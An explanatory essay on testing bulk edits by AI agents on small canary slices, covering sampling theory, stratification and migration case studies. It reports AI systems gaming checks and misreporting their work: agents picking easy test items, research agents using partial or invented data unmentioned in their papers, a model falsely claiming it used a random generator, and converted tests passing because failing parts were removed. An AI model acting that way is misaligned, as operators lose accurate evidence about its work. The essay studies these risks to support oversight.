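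In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), models picked promising candidates from a long list of steels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing after the first 100 positions, though the effect was much weaker when models saw the candidates in small batches. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) offered models up to 160 options and also found a strong preference for early ones. The preference persisted when the researchers reversed the index numbers, so it depended on the order of the options rather than their labels. By contrast, most models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) chose about evenly across positions in randomly ordered lists of songs.

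None of these tasks asked for a random choice, but they suggest that an agent could return something close to the first rows of a long list of accounts, even when it has the whole list.

The agent's description of its own method isn't reliable either. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a paper on measuring social bias, told models to answer at random and found that most still had consistent preferences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) prints sample answers from a Llama model trained to give more varied replies. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the model answered 53 and added that the number "came from a cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator", but that statement is no evidence that any generator ran.

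### Letting the agent call a generator

Most agents that can carry out a bulk operation can also run code, so they don't need to pick random numbers themselves. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, object that using an outside program hides the model's weakness without fixing it. That is a fair point about what models can do, but it doesn't matter to an operator who just needs 200 random accounts.

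When Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a Python tool, the models wrote sensible code that called a random number function, but the results were still heavily biased. The researchers suspect that the sandbox, the closed environment in which the code ran, started each time from the same hidden seed. Instructing the models to set the seed from the current time made the results more reliable. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this consistently, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left the line out.

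A repeated seed does less harm to a canary slice than it did in that experiment, because the operator needs only one draw of 200 accounts, and a generator with a fixed seed still scatters them over the list. But in the next operation on the same list, the same accounts go first again.

The agent shouldn't invent the seed or salt either. Guo and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for random 16-character strings and collected 1,000 from each. All six clearly favoured some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with the same eight characters. An agent that did this might produce nearly the same salt for every job. Gu and colleagues found the same weakness in seeds that models chose for themselves.

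### An agent that picks its own test

A more serious reason to keep the choice away from the agent is that it may favor easy accounts. Developers generally train agents to finish jobs, and the agent gets to finish this one if the slice passes. It may also have read the accounts and be able to tell which have a complete address, one currency and no exceptions. If it picks those, being chosen becomes negatively correlated with failing, and the slice looks better than the remainder. A more capable agent could make this worse because it might predict its own mistakes more accurately.

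An agent can start with easy items without intending to deceive anyone, just as a careful human developer often starts with a few simple cases to check that everything works. The harm comes from treating those cases as evidence about the rest.

A limited search found no study in which an agent picks the canary slice for its own bulk operation. The closest evidence comes from Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), whose paper *The More You Automate, the Less You See* examines two systems that automate machine-learning research. They gave each system 20 invented datasets of increasing difficulty and told it to choose four for evaluating its method. The datasets had meaningless names, and their order changed at random in every run.

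The Agent Laboratory system usually did not choose datasets by difficulty. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

The other system, The AI Scientist v2, made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when the list included the best previous score on each dataset. Without the scores, the figure was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected from an even choice. Scores were higher on easier datasets, so they indicated which datasets were easier.

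This partly supports the worry, but the motive is unclear. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets while planning, before it had run anything, and it may have taken a high previous score as a sign that a dataset was well established. Luo and colleagues didn't find that either system favoured datasets on which its own method did well. The systems also relied on 2025 models, and choosing datasets for a paper is different from choosing customers for a trial edit. It is reasonable to expect an agent to use visible signs of difficulty, but not to assume that it will always use them in its own favour.

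Both systems also sometimes tested their methods on only part of the data they had received, or on data they had made up, and the finished papers did not always mention it. In one case, the reason recorded in the log was faster training or prototyping. An agent with a properly drawn slice could similarly replace an account that responds slowly with one that doesn't, and its final report might not mention the swap. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for problems of this kind, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone and 74% with the logs and code as well.

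So the agent can draw the slice, provided that it has no discretion over the result. The operator's system freezes the list and generates the salt. The agent, or a short script, computes the hashes and returns 200 IDs. Before the agent edits anything, the operator's system repeats the calculation, which takes seconds for 100,000 accounts, and checks that the IDs match. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its state between calls. A company could build the draw into such a tool, with a log that the agent can't change.

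After the edits, the system compares the accounts the agent changed with the 200 it was supposed to change. The operator decides whether to replace any the agent skipped.

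## Stratified slices that include edge cases

A random slice of 200 accounts has only a one-in-three chance of revealing the fault in the linked accounts. An operator who suspects those accounts can do much better with a stratified slice. The operator divides the target list into strata, groups of items that share a property likely to affect whether the operation succeeds, and draws a set number of accounts from each. Linked accounts are an edge case, a rare or extreme kind of item on which the agent may behave differently. Giving them their own stratum guarantees that the slice includes some.

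Every account must belong to exactly one stratum. If an account fits two descriptions, such as being linked and having an unpaid bill, the operator can rank the descriptions and assign each account to the first one that fits. The operator then counts the accounts in each stratum and draws at random within it, using the same salted hash as for a simple random slice. The random draw still matters because someone choosing 20 linked accounts by hand may pick 20 subsidiaries of one familiar company.

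### Dividing the slice among the strata

Suppose the strata are free accounts, paying accounts with no parent company, and linked accounts. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the slice as it has of the list. This produces the miniature described earlier, with a single linked account. Equal allocation gives each stratum 66 or 67 places, which suits an operator who wants to compare the strata.

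An operator who wants the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate can use Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's share of the slice proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a failure rate of *p*, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Suppose the operator guesses that the agent will corrupt 40% of the linked accounts and 0.1% of the others. The linked accounts then have a weight of 500 × 0.49, or 245, and the others 99,500 × 0.032, or about 3,145, so the linked accounts get 14 of the 200 places. However, the operator has to guess the failure rates before running the slice that measures them.

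Many operators will use a rougher method and give extra places to the strata they worry about. They may also consider how serious any damage would be.

### The dispute over random and partition testing

Software testers have argued about this choice since the late 1970s. They pick inputs for a program instead of accounts for an agent, but the mathematics is the same. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and takes some from each, as in a stratified slice, while random testing ignores the groups. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to a 1978 book that recommended random testing for a program's final tests and a 1979 book that called it "probably the poorest" way to design test cases.

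Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, used simulation to compare partition testing with random testing. They divided the inputs into 25 or 50 groups and ran either one test from each group or the same number of random tests. Each group had a 2% chance of being one where the program failed on almost all inputs; in the other groups, it failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. Partition testing did only slightly better, even though most groups were nearly all good or nearly all bad, which should have favored it, and 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests. If dividing the inputs takes much work, a tester might do better to skip it and run a few more random tests.

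Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result so counterintuitive that they repeated the simulations, varying the number of groups, the share of bad groups and how uniform each group was. Random testing was always at least 80% as effective as partition testing. The gap widened when they made the groups with high failure rates smaller, so that random tests were less likely to reach them.

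In another simulation, Hamlet and Taylor used one exposed group and 24 "hidden" groups, which random tests seldom reached. When overall failure rates were low, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden group had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If that chance was 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. They concluded that dividing the inputs helps only if it sends more tests to the places where the program can fail.

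Linked accounts make a good stratum because they are rare and the agent often gets them wrong. A separate stratum for each country won't help much if the agent handles every country equally well.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish looking for failures from gaining confidence that a program works. They calculate that one successful test in each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, which is about what 100 random tests would give. An operator can choose strata that make failures easier to find, but 200 accounts without a failure still can't establish a very low failure rate for the whole list.

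### Why proportional allocation is never worse than random

In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed algebraically, rather than by simulation, that partition testing can be better or worse than random testing, depending on how the failures are distributed among the groups. A tester seldom knows this distribution in advance. But if all the groups are the same size and the tester takes the same number of tests from each, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to catch a failure, however the failures are distributed.

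Strata are rarely the same size, but Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the result to groups of any size, as long as the number of tests from each group is proportional to its size.

The proof is short. Let *wᵢ* be a stratum's share of the list, *θᵢ* its failure rate and *n* the size of the slice. The overall failure rate *θ* is the sum of *wᵢθᵢ* over all the strata. A random slice misses every failure with probability (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. A proportional slice takes *nwᵢ* items from each stratum, so its chance of missing every failure is the product of (1 − *θᵢ*) raised to the power *nwᵢ*. This can be rewritten as:

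[(1 − *θ*₁)^*w*₁ × (1 − *θ*₂)^*w*₂ × …]ⁿ

The expression in brackets is the weighted geometric mean of the strata's success rates, and 1 − *θ* is their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so the proportional slice is never more likely to miss. The two means are equal only if every stratum has the same failure rate.

In the billing example, the success rate is 0.6 for linked accounts and 1 for the rest. The arithmetic mean is 0.998 and the geometric mean is 0.6^0.005, or about 0.99745. Raising each mean to the power of 200 gives the chance of missing the fault, which is 67% for a random slice and 60% for a proportional slice. The proportional slice therefore catches the fault 40% of the time, compared with 33% for the random slice.

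Chen and colleagues also report a proof that any other allocation does worse than random testing for some arrangement of failures. Proportional allocation is therefore the only safe choice for an operator who has no idea where the failures are.

The guarantee holds only if the strata don't overlap and the draw within each is random. It applies to two slices of the same size and covers only the chance of catching at least one failure, not how serious that failure is. On average, both slices contain the same number of failures.

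The proportional shares also have to be whole numbers, as they are here. In a slice of 100, the linked accounts' share would be half a place. Chen and colleagues describe a simple rule for such cases, in which the operator gives every stratum one place, then gives each further place to the stratum with the smallest fraction of its items chosen so far. For a slice of 100, this gives 89 free accounts, 10 paying ones and one linked one, so the guarantee is only approximate.

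The proof also assumes that the same item can be drawn twice. This condition matters more for canary slices than for software tests, because an agent edits each account only once. *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement* (Leung, Tse and colleagues, 2000) shows that the guarantee fails if repeats are impossible. In its example, ten inputs are split into two groups of five, with one bad input in each group. Two random tests catch a failure 37.8% of the time, but one test from each group does so only 36% of the time. The same would be true of ten shards with one bad shard in each half. For a slice of 200 accounts out of 100,000, the loss is less than a tenth of a percentage point, which an operator can ignore.

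The result also extends to cases where nobody can tell whether a single edit is right. Testers then check whether several results are consistent, which they call metamorphic testing. For example, the sine of an angle should stay the same after the tester adds 360 degrees. In the billing job, two accounts with the same parent company might be expected to end up with the same parent billing address, and an operator can check that without knowing the address. The operator would draw a sample of pairs, since there may be far too many to check them all. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) prove in *PSALM* that drawing such groups in proportion is never worse than drawing them at random, however the tester divides them. Drawing in proportion also generally caught more faults than existing methods in tests on eight programs with 184 deliberately faulty versions.

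### Two faults and four slices

The guarantee that proportional allocation is never worse than random testing is a modest one. Ntafos argued in 1998 that a random slice is already proportional on average, so proportional allocation makes a strong method perform like a weak one. Chen and colleagues reply that random testing can miss a small group entirely, and that they never claimed proportional allocation was the best choice for a tester who knows something about the failures. They cite an experiment with faulty programs in which a refined form of proportional sampling was about 7.5% better than random testing on average.

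In the billing example, proportional allocation raises the chance of catching the fault only from 33% to 40%. But if the operator gives the linked accounts 20 places in the slice, the chance of missing it is 0.6^20, or less than one in 10,000.

But the operator might be wrong about the linked accounts. Suppose the agent edits all of them correctly and corrupts 1% of the unlinked accounts instead. The table shows how well four different 200-account slices detect each fault. It treats all the unlinked accounts as one stratum.

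| Slice | Linked | Unlinked | Catches a fault in 40% of linked accounts | Catches a fault in 1% of unlinked accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 1 | about 199 | 33% | 86% |
| Proportional | 1 | 199 | 40% | 86% |
| Some extra linked accounts | 20 | 180 | over 99.9% | 84% |
| Mostly linked accounts | 150 | 50 | over 99.9% | 39% |

Including 20 linked accounts in the slice is worthwhile because it makes the operator almost certain to catch a fault in the linked accounts and lowers the chance of catching the other fault by only about three percentage points. Adding another 130 barely improves the chance of catching the linked-account fault and makes the slice much worse at catching the other one.

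Leung and colleagues describe a rule that explains the difference. A slice is at least as good as a random one if it includes a larger fraction of the items from strata with higher failure rates, again assuming that repeats are possible. The operator only needs to know which strata have higher failure rates, not the rates themselves. Giving linked accounts extra places follows this rule for the first fault but breaks it for the second.

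### How to find edge cases

So far the operator has known that linked accounts might be a problem, but on a real list somebody has to discover this. The easiest way is to count how many accounts have each value in each field, then look at the rare values, such as a currency that only 12 accounts use or a blank country field. For numbers and dates, the operator looks at the smallest and largest values, along with zero, negative amounts and dates such as 29 February.

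Boundaries in the instruction also produce edge cases. Suppose the agent has to treat accounts differently if they are more than 30 days overdue. If its script tests for "30 or more", it will be wrong only for accounts exactly 30 days overdue, so the slice should include accounts at 29, 30 and 31 days. Chen and colleagues note that mistakes in a program's conditions typically affect a narrow strip of inputs, which a small random sample can easily miss.

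Past failures are another good source. Hamlet and Taylor propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to fail. Their list includes code with a history of failure, code that changed late in the project, code by the least experienced programmer and code that makes somebody uneasy. For customer accounts, the equivalents might be accounts that failed in an earlier bulk operation, accounts that staff have corrected by hand and accounts that came from another company's database after a merger. Asking the support team which accounts worry them may turn up more.

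Some faults appear only when two properties occur together. The agent may handle euro accounts and unpaid bills correctly, but fail on a euro account with an unpaid bill. Covering every combination of properties soon becomes impossible, since ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, describe software that generates test sets covering every pair of values, or every triple or larger combination if the tester wants. Such a set is called a covering array. For three properties with two values each, four accounts cover every pair:

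| Currency | Payment | Unpaid bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar | Card | No |
| Dollar | Invoice | Yes |
| Euro | Card | Yes |
| Euro | Invoice | No |

The saving grows quickly with the number of properties. Six rows are enough to cover every pair of values for ten yes-or-no properties.

Covering arrays have limits in a bulk operation. A software tester can invent an input for each row, but an operator needs a real account that matches the row, and there may not be one. The four rows above also leave out some combinations of three values, such as a euro account that pays by invoice and has an unpaid bill. Testing one account per row can also miss a frequent failure. If the agent fails on 40% of euro accounts with unpaid bills, one such account will probably pass. The operator can use the array to find combinations worth including, then draw several accounts for each of the most worrying ones.

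All these methods rely on fields that somebody has already defined. Counting countries or currencies won't reveal a note such as "send bills to head office" in an address field. Clustering can help find such notes. A program turns the text of each record into a list of numbers, so that similar records have similar numbers, then groups the records whose numbers are close. The operator reads a few records from each small group and a few that don't fit any group. Any group that looks relevant becomes a stratum. However, the groups depend on what the program treats as similar, and may reflect the language of the notes more than anything that affects billing.

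Adaptive random testing, which Chen and colleagues describe, is a related method that spreads the slice out directly, without groups. The tester draws several random candidates, picks the one least like the tests already run, and repeats. In a study of 12 faulty programs, this method found the first failure with far fewer tests in nine of them, up to 50% fewer. The improvement was negligible in the other three, where the failing inputs were scattered rather than clustered. *A revisit of three studies related to random testing* identifies diversity as a key reason such methods work. But the chance of choosing any given account is hard to calculate with this method, so an operator who wants to estimate the failure rate should keep these accounts separate from the randomly drawn ones.

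The agent can also look for odd cases. The operator might have it read the instruction and a few thousand records, then describe the kinds of account it would find hard to edit. It may notice things nobody thought to count, such as two accounts with the same name or a company whose billing contact has left. The operator can also ask for several dry runs on the same records and look for accounts where the proposed edits differ. Repeated runs won't reveal errors the agent makes every time.

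An agent that picks its own test may favour easy accounts, so it should propose strata and leave the choice of accounts to the random draw. The agent writes a query for each stratum, the operator's system counts the matching accounts, and the hash picks among them. The proportional guarantee holds for any division of the list, even a bad one. If the operator goes further and gives 40 of the 200 places to strata that turn out to be useless, the other 160 still have about an 80% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of the remaining accounts.

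### Correcting for an uneven slice

When a slice includes extra linked accounts, its failure rate doesn't directly show the rate for the whole list. Suppose the agent corrupts eight of the 20 linked accounts and none of the 180 others. The slice's failure rate is eight in 200, or 4%, which is 20 times the true rate for the list.

To correct this, the operator multiplies each stratum's failure rate by its share of the list and adds the results:

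(8/20 × 0.005) + (0/180 × 0.995) = 0.002, or 0.2%

The same calculation works with numbers of accounts. The slice contains 20 of the 500 linked accounts, so each represents 25. Eight corrupted accounts in the slice therefore suggest about 200 on the whole list.

This matches the true figure exactly because the example is tidy. Another draw of 20 might include 6 or 11 corrupted accounts, which would give an estimate of 0.15% or 0.275%. The typical error is still only about 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for 200 accounts drawn at random, because the stratified slice has more accounts from the group where outcomes vary.

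The 180 clean accounts only rule out failure rates above about 1.65% among the unlinked accounts, with 95% confidence. Around 1,640 unlinked accounts could still be corrupted without the slice having detected them, far more than the estimated 200. The operator should therefore treat 0.2% as a best estimate and allow for a true rate several times higher.

A single weighted figure can also hide a high failure rate in a small stratum. An operator who allows a failure rate of up to 0.5% might see 0.2% and let the agent continue, even though it is corrupting two in five linked accounts. It's better to report the result for each stratum first and use the weighted figure only to estimate the total.

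The weights have to come from the frozen list. If an operator notices that the failures in a slice all have blank postcodes and then makes a stratum of such accounts, that slice can't fairly measure the stratum's failure rate, because the operator chose the group based on those failures. The operator can add the stratum to the next slice and measure it there.

### Edge cases that nobody expects

An operator can only make strata for properties that a person or program has identified. Hamlet and Taylor point out that for any program, some division of the inputs would expose every fault, but that finding it requires already knowing the faults. They compare drawing the groups after the faults are known to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

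This is a good reason to fill most of the slice at random from the general population of accounts, since a random draw can include kinds that nobody listed. If 150 places go to linked accounts, the other 50 are much less likely to include those kinds.

A small random sample, however, is unlikely to catch very rare and serious failures. Hamlet and Taylor consider partition testing the only way to deal with catastrophic failures that may be too infrequent to appear before it's too late. If five accounts on the list belong to hospitals whose service would stop after a billing error, a random slice of 200 has about a 1% chance of including any of them. An operator has to look for such accounts deliberately, even if it's then safest to leave them out of the bulk operation.

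### Too many strata

There seems to be no end to the edge cases an operator can find. If 200 accounts are split equally among 100 strata, each stratum gets two, and two clean accounts rule out only failure rates above about 78%, with 95% confidence. To rule out a 5% failure rate in one stratum, the operator needs 59 clean accounts, or 1,180 for 20 strata. Hamlet and Taylor call this problem "divide and founder", because each division adds another group that needs its own evidence.

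This appears to contradict a result that Chen and colleagues describe, that splitting the groups further while keeping the allocation proportional never lowers the chance of catching at least one failure. The tester can keep splitting until there is one equal-sized group for each test. In the billing example, the operator would sort the accounts by some property, such as age, cut the list into 200 blocks of 500 and draw one account at random from each. This is much like taking every 500th account, but the random draws avoid the trouble with repeating patterns.

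Both results are right because they concern different questions. Fine strata spread the slice over the list and make it more likely to contain a failure, but they don't provide enough evidence to declare each stratum safe. Operators can therefore use many strata, though they should expect separate conclusions only for the few with a decent number of accounts.

When the list of strata is too long, the operator can drop those that have no plausible connection with the edit. A customer's language is unlikely to affect a change to the billing currency, but it may well matter if the agent is writing emails. One item can also represent several strata. A linked euro account with an unpaid bill tests three properties at once, although if the agent corrupts it, the operator has to work out which property caused the error.

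### The accounts that go first

Adding extra edge cases to a slice puts real customers with unusual accounts at greater risk. In the slice with 20 linked accounts, a linked account has a 4% chance of going first, and an unlinked account has a 0.18% chance. If the company ran such an operation every month with a new draw, about 39% of linked accounts would be in at least one slice within a year, compared with about 2% of the others.

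Leaving edge cases out of the slice doesn't protect them, since the agent will edit them anyway if the slice passes. The following table includes damage from both the slice and the remainder, assuming the operator stops the agent if the slice contains any corrupted account.

| Linked accounts in the slice | Chance of catching the fault | Average number corrupted in the slice | Average number corrupted in the whole operation |
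|---|---|---|---|
| Random slice | 33% | 0.4 | 134 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 120 |
| 6 | 95% | 2.4 | 12 |
| 11 | 99.6% | 4.4 | 5 |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 8 | 8 |

With this fault, the total damage is lowest with 11 linked accounts in the slice. Adding more increases the damage within the slice and prevents almost none outside it. But the operator doesn't know the failure rate in advance, and using 20 linked accounts instead of 11 helps catch faults that are harder to detect. If the agent corrupted only 10% of linked accounts, a slice with 11 would reveal the fault about 69% of the time, and a slice with 20 about 88%.

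If the agent edits the linked accounts one at a time and somebody checks each before it continues, the average damage falls from eight accounts to one. The agent would stop at the first corrupted account, after 2.5 edits on average, and the chance of catching the fault within 20 accounts is the same as before. This takes longer and works only if the damage is visible right away. Stopping at the first failure also gives a poorer estimate of the failure rate, but the operator needs to fix the instruction before worrying about the exact rate.

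## Slices for improving the agent and slices for checking it

Suppose an operator runs the slice with 20 linked accounts and the agent corrupts eight of them. The operator stops the run, restores the eight accounts and looks for a common cause. All eight send their invoices to a parent company, a case the instruction didn't mention. The operator adds a sentence about parent companies and has the agent edit the eight accounts again, and this time it edits them all correctly.

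The operator has poor evidence that releasing the remainder now is safe, because they judged the improved instruction on the same accounts that helped improve it.

### Why one slice can't do both

The argument has three premises:

1. The operator revises the instruction until the accounts in the slice pass.
2. Some revisions fix those accounts without fixing others like them.
3. The slice passes after either sort of revision, so a pass doesn't show which sort the operator has made.

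If all three are true, success on the slice will on average overstate success elsewhere.

The first just describes how people work. If an operator's third wording fails on the slice, they write a fourth, so only a wording that passes the slice is ever used on the remainder. The operator was going to get a pass eventually, however good or bad the final wording was.

Luck alone can produce a misleading pass. Suppose that, whatever the wording, each linked account has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted on each attempt. One attempt at the 20 linked accounts then corrupts none of them about 12% of the time (0.9^20). An operator who tries five wordings has a 48% chance of seeing at least one clean result, even though all five are equally bad. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes this as an implicit multiple-comparisons problem, which standard significance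 levels don't capture.

The problem is worse because the operator also reads the failures. If two of the eight accounts belong to the same firm, adding that firm's address to the instructions fixes both but helps no other firm. A revision can also break accounts that used to pass. "Send invoices to the parent company" is right for the eight accounts but wrong for a subsidiary that pays its own bills. If the agent retries only the eight, the operator won't see that mistake.

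The textbook remedy, according to *Preserving Statistical Validity*, is to collect a fresh sample. Here the operator takes the next accounts in the hashed order, again including 20 linked ones. If the revised instruction still corrupts 10% of linked accounts, this slice has an 88% chance of revealing the problem. Without the second slice, the agent would then corrupt about 48 of the 480 remaining linked accounts.

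Once somebody uses a slice's failures to repair the agent again, the slice is no longer fresh. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeatedly using a holdout set (data kept back for checking) can easily lead to overfitting to it. The paper offers an algorithm for reusing a holdout set safely, but an operator with 100,000 accounts can just draw another 200. Rare strata run out sooner, and at 20 per slice, the 500 linked accounts last for 25 slices.

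Using a fresh slice for each wording prevents fitting, but a bad wording can still pass by luck. If the operator writes five wordings that each fail 10% of the time and tests each on its own 20 linked accounts, the chance that at least one passes is 48%. The slice therefore has to be larger when the operator expects several attempts. With 44 linked accounts, each of these wordings passes about once in a hundred tries, and the chance that at least one of the five passes falls to about 5%.

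### Do short instructions transfer?

Many engineers would dispute that a revision can fix the slice and little else. An instruction of a few sentences can't hold the details of 200 accounts, so if it works on the slice, it has probably captured something general.

There is some theory behind this. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) gives an informal version: if a model can be described in *k* bits, its result on a test set of *N* items is very unlikely to be too good by more than about *c*√(*k*/*N*), where *c* is a small constant. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, apply a similar bound to prompts:

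error on new items ≤ error on the slice + √((*m* ln *V* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

Here *m* is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the prompt, *V* is the number of possible tokens, *n* is the number of items and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose the operator adds a sentence of 30 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, and sets *δ* to 5%. With 200 randomly drawn accounts, the last term is about 0.9, so the true failure rate could be about 90 percentage points above the slice's rate. Reducing that gap to five points would take about 65,000 accounts.

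The instruction may still transfer well, because the bound allows for every possible string of 30 tokens, and nearly all of those are gibberish. Akinwande and colleagues get much tighter bounds by giving more weight to prompts that are likely under a language model.

Their experiments are more informative. A program built prompts for an image classifier one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each step and keeping whatever worked best. Even so, the prompts barely overfit when the program had plenty of images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the better classifier's error was 2.3% on the training images and 2.8% on new ones. When the program had only 20 images per class, or 200 in all, the error was 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on new ones. A person adjusting an instruction tries far fewer wordings than that program, so the gap should usually be smaller. But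 the slice in the billing example also has 200 items, and short prompts built from that many images did much worse on new ones.

Results for language models are mixed. *GEPA* (2025) presents a method in which a model reads its failures and rewrites its own prompt, and reports that such instructions can generalise well. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reimplemented the method and gave it 30 hard arithmetic problems. The rewritten prompts solved 34.0% of 50 new problems, while the original prompt solved 62.4%. Singh thinks that clusters of similar failures pushed the prompt towards a narrow strategy. This was a small test by a single author on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and the method did no harm on a set of logic puzzles. In a milder case from *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 new ones.

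*P^2O* (2026) argues that its rewritten prompts contain real strategies rather than memorised answers. One reason it gives is that the system kept a change only if it also helped on 300 separate problems. This supports the claim that instructions can transfer, but the evidence depends on the kind of separate check the operator hoped to skip.

An operator can find out whether a particular kind of job needs the second slice by comparing the revised instruction's success rate on the retried accounts with its rate on fresh ones. The operator has to compare accounts of the same kind, such as linked accounts with linked accounts, because a slice of failures is harder than the list as a whole. A single comparison of 20 accounts with 20 others shows little. If the two rates stay close over many operations and many revisions, the team has good grounds for dropping the second slice. Collecting this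 evidence takes fairly little extra time because the agent has to edit the fresh accounts anyway, and the team only has to wait for those edits and check them.

Even a good result applies only to the current list. *TextReg* (2026) notes that a tuned prompt may keep working on new items from the same source but do worse on slightly different tasks. An operator who saves the instruction for next year's billing change, or for another company's database, should check it again.

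### Airbnb's test files

Code migrations are useful for examining this distinction because several companies have published accounts of them. Airbnb, Slack and Asana each used language models to move their tests from Enzyme, an ageing library for testing parts of web pages, to a newer one called React Testing Library. The two libraries work so differently that engineers can't just replace each Enzyme command with a React Testing Library one.

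*Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, March 2025) describes Airbnb's conversion of nearly 3,500 test files. A script took each file through a series of steps, including running the converted tests and checking the code for type and style errors. When a step failed, the script gave the model the error messages and let it try again. The first bulk run finished 75% of the files in four hours.

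That left almost 900 files. The engineers ran them all to find common problems, then picked five to ten files with one of those problems. They changed the prompts or scripts, retried those files to confirm the fix, and ran all the remaining files. After four days of repeating this loop, which Airbnb calls "sample, tune, sweep", 97% of the files were complete. People finished the last files by hand in another week.

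Hand-picking the samples was sensible because they were purely for improvement. To understand a fault, an engineer needs to compare several examples of it, and most files in a random sample have either no fault or a different one. In the billing example, a random slice would seldom contain enough corrupted accounts to show a pattern. Singh's experiments also support working from failures, since two methods that gave the model only scores or general criticism, without specific failed problems, never improved the prompt.

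These files are useless for estimating a success rate because the engineers picked them for failing. They fail more often than the rest before the fix, and they pass more often than similar files afterward because the engineers kept working until they passed. A fresh random sample avoids both biases.

Covey-Brandt doesn't mention a fresh sample, but the 97% covers all the files, each of which had to pass its own checks, so it isn't an overestimate from a fitted slice. If a fix worked only on the five to ten files in the sample, the others stayed unfinished in the next run and the engineers saw them again. This case doesn't show that short instructions transfer, because the prompts were 40,000 to 100,000 tokens long by the end. Much of that was related code from the project, though, and Covey-Brandt credits the choice of that code more than the wording.

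A "complete" file may still be a bad conversion. The items were tests, and a test can pass because the model removed the part that would have failed. The model had also retried many of the hardest files 50 to 100 times, which gave it many chances to find a version that satisfied the checks. Covey-Brandt says that Airbnb preserved the original intent of the tests and its overall code coverage, the share of the code that tests run, but coverage doesn't measure whether a test still verifies the right thing. A team in this position could compare 59 randomly chosen finished files with the originals. If all 59 are sound, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the conversions are bad. It might draw a separate sample from the files that needed dozens of retries.

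### Slack's two success rates

Slack's earlier project shows how hard it can be to compare a chosen sample with a larger run. Slack's *Balancing Old Tricks with New Feats* describes work that was nearing its end in May 2024 and used Claude 2.1, so its results are weak evidence of what models can do now. Slack combined the model with an ordinary conversion program and reported a conversion success rate of 80% on selected files. Across a larger set of 338 files, about 500 of 2,300 test cases (22%) ran and passed after conversion.

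Slack's 80% and 22% figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that Slack tuned its tool to some convenient files and that it failed on the others. The 80% comes from nine files, three easy, three medium and three complex. People compared the converted code with a quality rubric and judged that 80% of the content was accurate. The 22% is the share of test cases that ran and passed.

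Code can be mostly right and still not run. One bad import at the top of a file can stop every test in it, and Slack notes that its pass rate leaves out correct conversions that failed for reasons like this. As a rough illustration, suppose a test passes only if seven separate parts of it are right, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The test then passes 21% of the time (0.8^7), so both of Slack's figures could describe work of the same quality.

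The nine files may well have been easier than average, or the engineers may have used them while improving the prompts, but Slack's post doesn't say. To show whether either was true, Slack could have reported the pass rate for the nine files or applied the rubric to a random sample of the 338. An operator comparing two slices should apply the same check to both.

### Current advice and recent migrations

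Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, recommends saving a list of the files that need changing and writing a script to go through it. It advises users to "refine your prompt based on what goes wrong with the first 2-3 files" before running the script on the full list. This is a slice for improving the agent, with no separate check afterward. The guide doesn't say how to choose the files, so someone who starts at the top of the list will have the problems that come with using the first rows.

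Trying two or three files takes little work and can expose a basic misunderstanding, but it gives very weak evidence about anything else. Even if the operator drew three files at random and changed nothing afterwards, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63%, with 95% confidence.

The same guide gives more attention to checking the work itself, and recommends tests or other checks that the agent can run, as well as a second agent that reviews changes without having seen the first one's reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* describes a command that splits a migration among dozens or hundreds of agents, each of which tests its own changes and opens a pull request, but doesn't mention a trial slice. A separate reviewer is valuable, but it doesn't replace checking items that weren't used to adjust the prompt. If the operator has fitted the prompt to three files,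 a perfect reviewer will correctly approve those files even if the prompt fails on others.

Asana finished migrating off Enzyme in 2026 and published the prompt. *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) says the company ran up to four agents at once, each in a different directory, and told them to favour files that were easy to convert. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Asana had already converted about a quarter of more than 4,000 files in an earlier attempt that began in 2024, choosing the easiest and the most frequently updated.

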